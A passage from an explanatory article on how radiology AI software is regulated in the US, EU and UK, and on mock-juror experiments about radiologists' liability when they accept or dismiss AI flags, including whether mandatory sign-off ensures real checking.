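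Imidex also argued that a fault in the software would probably cause only minor injury. That is hard to accept if the fault leads to a missed lung cancer, unless a physician has actually read the X-ray first.

The US authorisation for the Samsung nodule detector that Imidex used for comparison covers nodules of 10 to 30 mm and excludes patients with other kinds of lung lesion. Nobody can know whether a patient meets these conditions without looking at the image, so the restriction only makes sense if a person reads the image. Most of the visible cancers that a Samsung detector missed in Sheffield were larger than 30 mm.

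The point at which readers may see the software's marks also varies. The FDA cleared qXR-LN as a second reader, to be used after the radiologist's own first reading, whereas the people writing reports in the LungIMPACT trial could see the marks from its sister product, qXR, throughout. In May 2026, the FDA cleared Fujifilm's Synapse Lung Nodule AI for CT screening as a concurrent reader, which radiologists use while they read the scan (FDA, 2026). The radiologist must have the original scan, and the software is not meant to separate benign from malignant nodules. In Fujifilm's test on 300 scans, 15 chest radiologists had a higher area under the curve with the software (0.835, compared with 0.768 without it) and took about 46 seconds less per scan.

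The FDA regulates products and generally leaves medical practice to doctors, so a radiologist who checks second-reader software's marks before reading the scan isn't necessarily breaking the law. But the maker didn't test the software for that use, and a patient's lawyer could raise that in court.

### A petition to skip the FDA's review

Most of these products reach the US market through a 510(k) notification, in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In October 2025, the company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to waive this step for many radiology products. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), a maker with one cleared product for detection, diagnosis or both could have sold others of any of these three types without a new review, provided it trained users and monitored the products after sale.

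The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that the exemption would let completely new products into hospitals, at a time when few companies had tested such software in prospective trials. The FDA received more than 45 comments before the deadline, most of them opposing the exemption, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

On 1 April 2026, the FDA refused a petition to exempt radiology AI from 510(k) review. Carey reports its reasons in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. When deciding whether to grant an exemption, the FDA considers, among other factors, whether users can easily notice a harmful change in the device before it hurts anyone. The petition argued that radiologists could do this by looking at the images. The FDA replied that a radiologist may not know the patient's true condition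 until after the software has contributed to a misdiagnosis. It gave the example of a mammogram, where a doctor often can't be sure whether the software's flag is right without a biopsy.

A radiologist can see that the software has marked a rib by mistake, but can't tell from one scan that an update has made it miss more hazy cancers. The FDA therefore holds that the radiologist's check cannot replace testing the software before it is sold.

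The agency also had practical evidence from several years of submissions under one product code. It had put every one on hold, each time partly because of problems with the maker's test methods or results. Many of those makers already had a cleared product.

The FDA instead pointed companies to predetermined change control plans, the kind of advance approval that the Cleveland vendor used for its update. Another 2026 FDA order, *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software*, created a class for measurement software that comes with such a plan.

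Rules for software that drafts whole reports are less settled. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper proposes no policy change, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from the consultancy Innolitics. In the paper, the FDA suggests rating risk partly by how independently the software acts, from only providing information to acting unsupervised. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way.

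### European certification and the AI Act

In the European Union, a maker needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation. Software that informs diagnosis is usually in class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation called a notified body has to check the maker's evidence. The certificate covers the purpose the maker has stated and supported with evidence, so one product can be certified to mark nodules and another, ChestLink, to report normal X-rays by itself. EU device law contains no general rule that a radiologist must confirm every result, though national law can add one.

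The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI in devices that a notified body must assess. Under Article 14, makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and can disregard or reverse the output. Makers must also enable the people overseeing a system to stay aware of "automation bias". Article 26 requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

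These articles don't require a second look at every image or set a minimum reading time. The Japanese eye-tracking experiment suggests that awareness may not help much. The requirement for authority looks more useful, because a radiologist can't oversee the software without the power to overrule or pause it.

None of this applies to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need certification under EU safety law, including medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment.

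### NICE and the professional bodies

In the UK, the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 require employers to make sure someone records a clinical evaluation of each X-ray or CT scan. That person doesn't have to be a radiologist, and reporting radiographers wrote some of the reports in LungIMPACT.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments and technology, has not recommended any AI product for interpreting chest X-rays, according to Woznitza and colleagues. Its review found too little evidence for a recommendation, so NICE only asked hospitals to evaluate the products carefully. One concern was that a reader who sees too many false flags might stop trusting the software or become less alert to cancers on images the software marks as normal. NICE's 2023 guidance on software for CT nodules also called for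 more research.

NICE had identified LungIMPACT as the only study that might answer the important questions about chest X-ray software. The trial has now answered one of them, and Woznitza and colleagues advise against using AI to reorder the queue of X-rays from family doctors. The lack of a recommendation does not stop hospitals from using chest software, and NHS England was already funding it for them.

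Professional bodies want radiologists to stay in charge. The Royal College of Radiologists' 2026 consultation draft reflects this in its advice on late software output. The American College of Radiology (2026), which represents more than 40,000 physicians and medical physicists, sent the FDA comments on the Harrison.ai petition. In an earlier statement, quoted by Bernstein and colleagues, the American College said that AI never takes the place of radiologists, who have a key role in supervising it. The American College and the European Society of Radiology were also among the five societies that issued the joint statement on buying and monitoring AI, in which they warned about both automation bias and its opposite.

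These societies represent radiologists, whose work the software might replace, so their insistence on a radiologist isn't independent evidence that one is needed. Their standards still matter in court because expert witnesses can cite them to show what a careful radiologist would have done.

### Mock jurors and a missed cancer

A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and caused the injury by doing so. The United States and Germany both apply this test, but American juries usually decide after hearing experts hired by each side, while German judges rely heavily on experts appointed by the court (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*).

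Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and other researchers tested how American jurors might judge a radiologist who missed something on an image. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 members of the public read about a lawsuit in which a radiologist had missed either bleeding in the brain or a chest abnormality that turned out to be lung cancer.

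The team randomly gave each person one of five versions, one of which had no AI. In the other four, the software either found the abnormality or missed it, as the radiologist had, and the description either included the software's error rate or left it out. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of participants who sided with the patient.

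| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist missed the cancer in every version of the lung cancer case, but participants were 13.5 percentage points more likely to side with the patient if the software had found it. When the software had also missed it, participants sided with the patient about as often as when no AI was used, so the software's miss gave the radiologist little or no legal protection.

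These participants read a summary and did not hear witnesses or deliberate as a jury, so the percentages predict real verdicts poorly. The comparison between versions is more convincing because only the information about AI differed.

### The pressure to agree

A radiologist who wants to avoid being sued has good reason to accept the software's flags. Dismissing a flag that turns out to be cancer looks worse to jurors than missing the same cancer without software. Accepting a false flag usually leads to a CT scan, which few patients would sue over. But Baird says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that patients have to go through the extra tests and worry, and that everyone pays for the added care.

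Bernstein and colleagues' Rhode Island experiment compared AI results kept on file with deleted ones. They assumed that agreeing with a recorded AI result is legally safer. The juror results support this when the AI flags something, but not when it flags nothing.

Even careful radiologists will sometimes dismiss a flag in a patient who has cancer. This happened with 150 nodule flags in LungIMPACT. A lawyer could show a jury the dismissed flag even if the reviewer had wanted a different finding followed up.

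Germany's system might not remove this pressure. Tacconelli and colleagues asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected AI advice on a chemotherapy dose. The patient was harmed in every version. When the AI recommended standard care, all three groups rated the doctor as more reasonable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. German physicians, who stood in for court experts, gave an average of 6.03 out of 7 for accepting it and 5.31 for rejecting it. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, the ratings did not differ meaningfully between accepting and rejecting it.

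The American results matched those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, a 2020 experiment about chemotherapy doses. Even the doctors who rejected standard advice scored above the middle of the scale. Advice on a chemotherapy dose can be compared with an established standard, but a faint spot on an X-ray often has none, so a court would be judging whether the radiologist saw what was there.

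### Telling jurors how often the software is wrong

Bernstein proposes giving jurors the software's error rates. He thinks people tend to assume AI is perfect and become more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes mistakes. In the brain-bleed case, when the software had found the bleed, the share of participants siding with the patient fell from 72.9% to 48.8% once they learned that half of the software's positive results were wrong.

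For lung cancer, the same information lowered the share only from 78.7% to 73.1%. With roughly 136 people in each group, that drop could easily be due to chance, as could the drop from 63.5% to 56.4% when the software had also missed the cancer. The proposal may well help in lung cancer cases, but this experiment doesn't show that it does.

It is fair to tell a jury what share of the AI's positive results are false. Jurors know from the start that the patient had cancer, while the radiologist saw one more flag among many false ones. In practice the share could be much higher than the 50% in the experiment. In the modelled results from Manchester, it was about 96%.

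Where cancer is rare, the share of negative results that are wrong is low even if the software is poor. A figure of 1% could therefore mislead a juror into thinking that the software is excellent and that a cancer it missed must have been almost impossible to see. A jury would also need to know the software's sensitivity, which is the share of cancers it detects, and preferably its results on cancers similar in size and position to the one it missed.

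### Reading twice

The same group tested whether the order of reading affects blame, in a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the software had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan only after seeing the flag, and in the other, both before and after seeing the software's result.

Nearly 75% of the participants found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it twice. This gives hospitals a legal reason to use software as a second reader, as VisiRad XR's authorisation already requires. But the radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so participants seem to have given credit for the effort of a second reading even though it didn't help the patient.

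### A signature without time to look

That result supports the common objection that a mandatory signature can be a formality. Reading 10,000 X-rays takes 167 hours at one minute each, but only 14 hours at five seconds each. A department that pays for only 14 hours can still have a radiologist sign every report, so patients should not take a signature as proof that someone checked areas such as the one behind the heart.

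The experiments on automation bias strengthen the objection. A signature from the Japanese radiologist who followed nearly all of the software's boxes would have done very little to make the report more accurate. More time might not have helped, since some radiologists defer to the software even after seeing the abnormality.

Supporters of sign-off reply that someone has to be accountable. Unlike software, a named doctor can explain a decision to a patient, lose a medical licence or pay damages, and the risk of blame gives that doctor a reason to look carefully. This is a strong argument for naming someone, but the juror experiments suggest that fear of blame also encourages radiologists to accept flags they would otherwise dismiss.

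Radiologists also don't control many of the causes of error. The hospital decides how much time they have and which product they use, and the maker decides what goes into an update. If the radiologist who signs takes all the blame, the hospital has less reason to pay for a proper check. The maker can be liable as well. A new EU directive treats software as a product, so it covers harm from defective software. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

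The head of a radiology department could answer for the choice of software, its threshold and the regular checks on images it clears, without anyone signing off each image. Patients would then have someone to hold responsible, even for a product that reports normal X-rays alone. This arrangement would not ensure that a radiologist reviews the cancers the software missed, so the case for checking each image depends on how many of those cancers a radiologist would catch.

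A department that requires signatures can test whether radiologists check the images before signing. Reading logs record how long an image was open before the radiologist signed, but a short time doesn't prove the check was skipped, because a few seconds may be enough to reject a mark the software placed on a pacemaker. Cases in which the software is known to be wrong are a better test, because a radiologist who never overrules it on those isn't checking. Recording the radiologist's opinion before the software's marks appear would also show that someone had read the image, and would give the radiologist better evidence in court than a signature alone.
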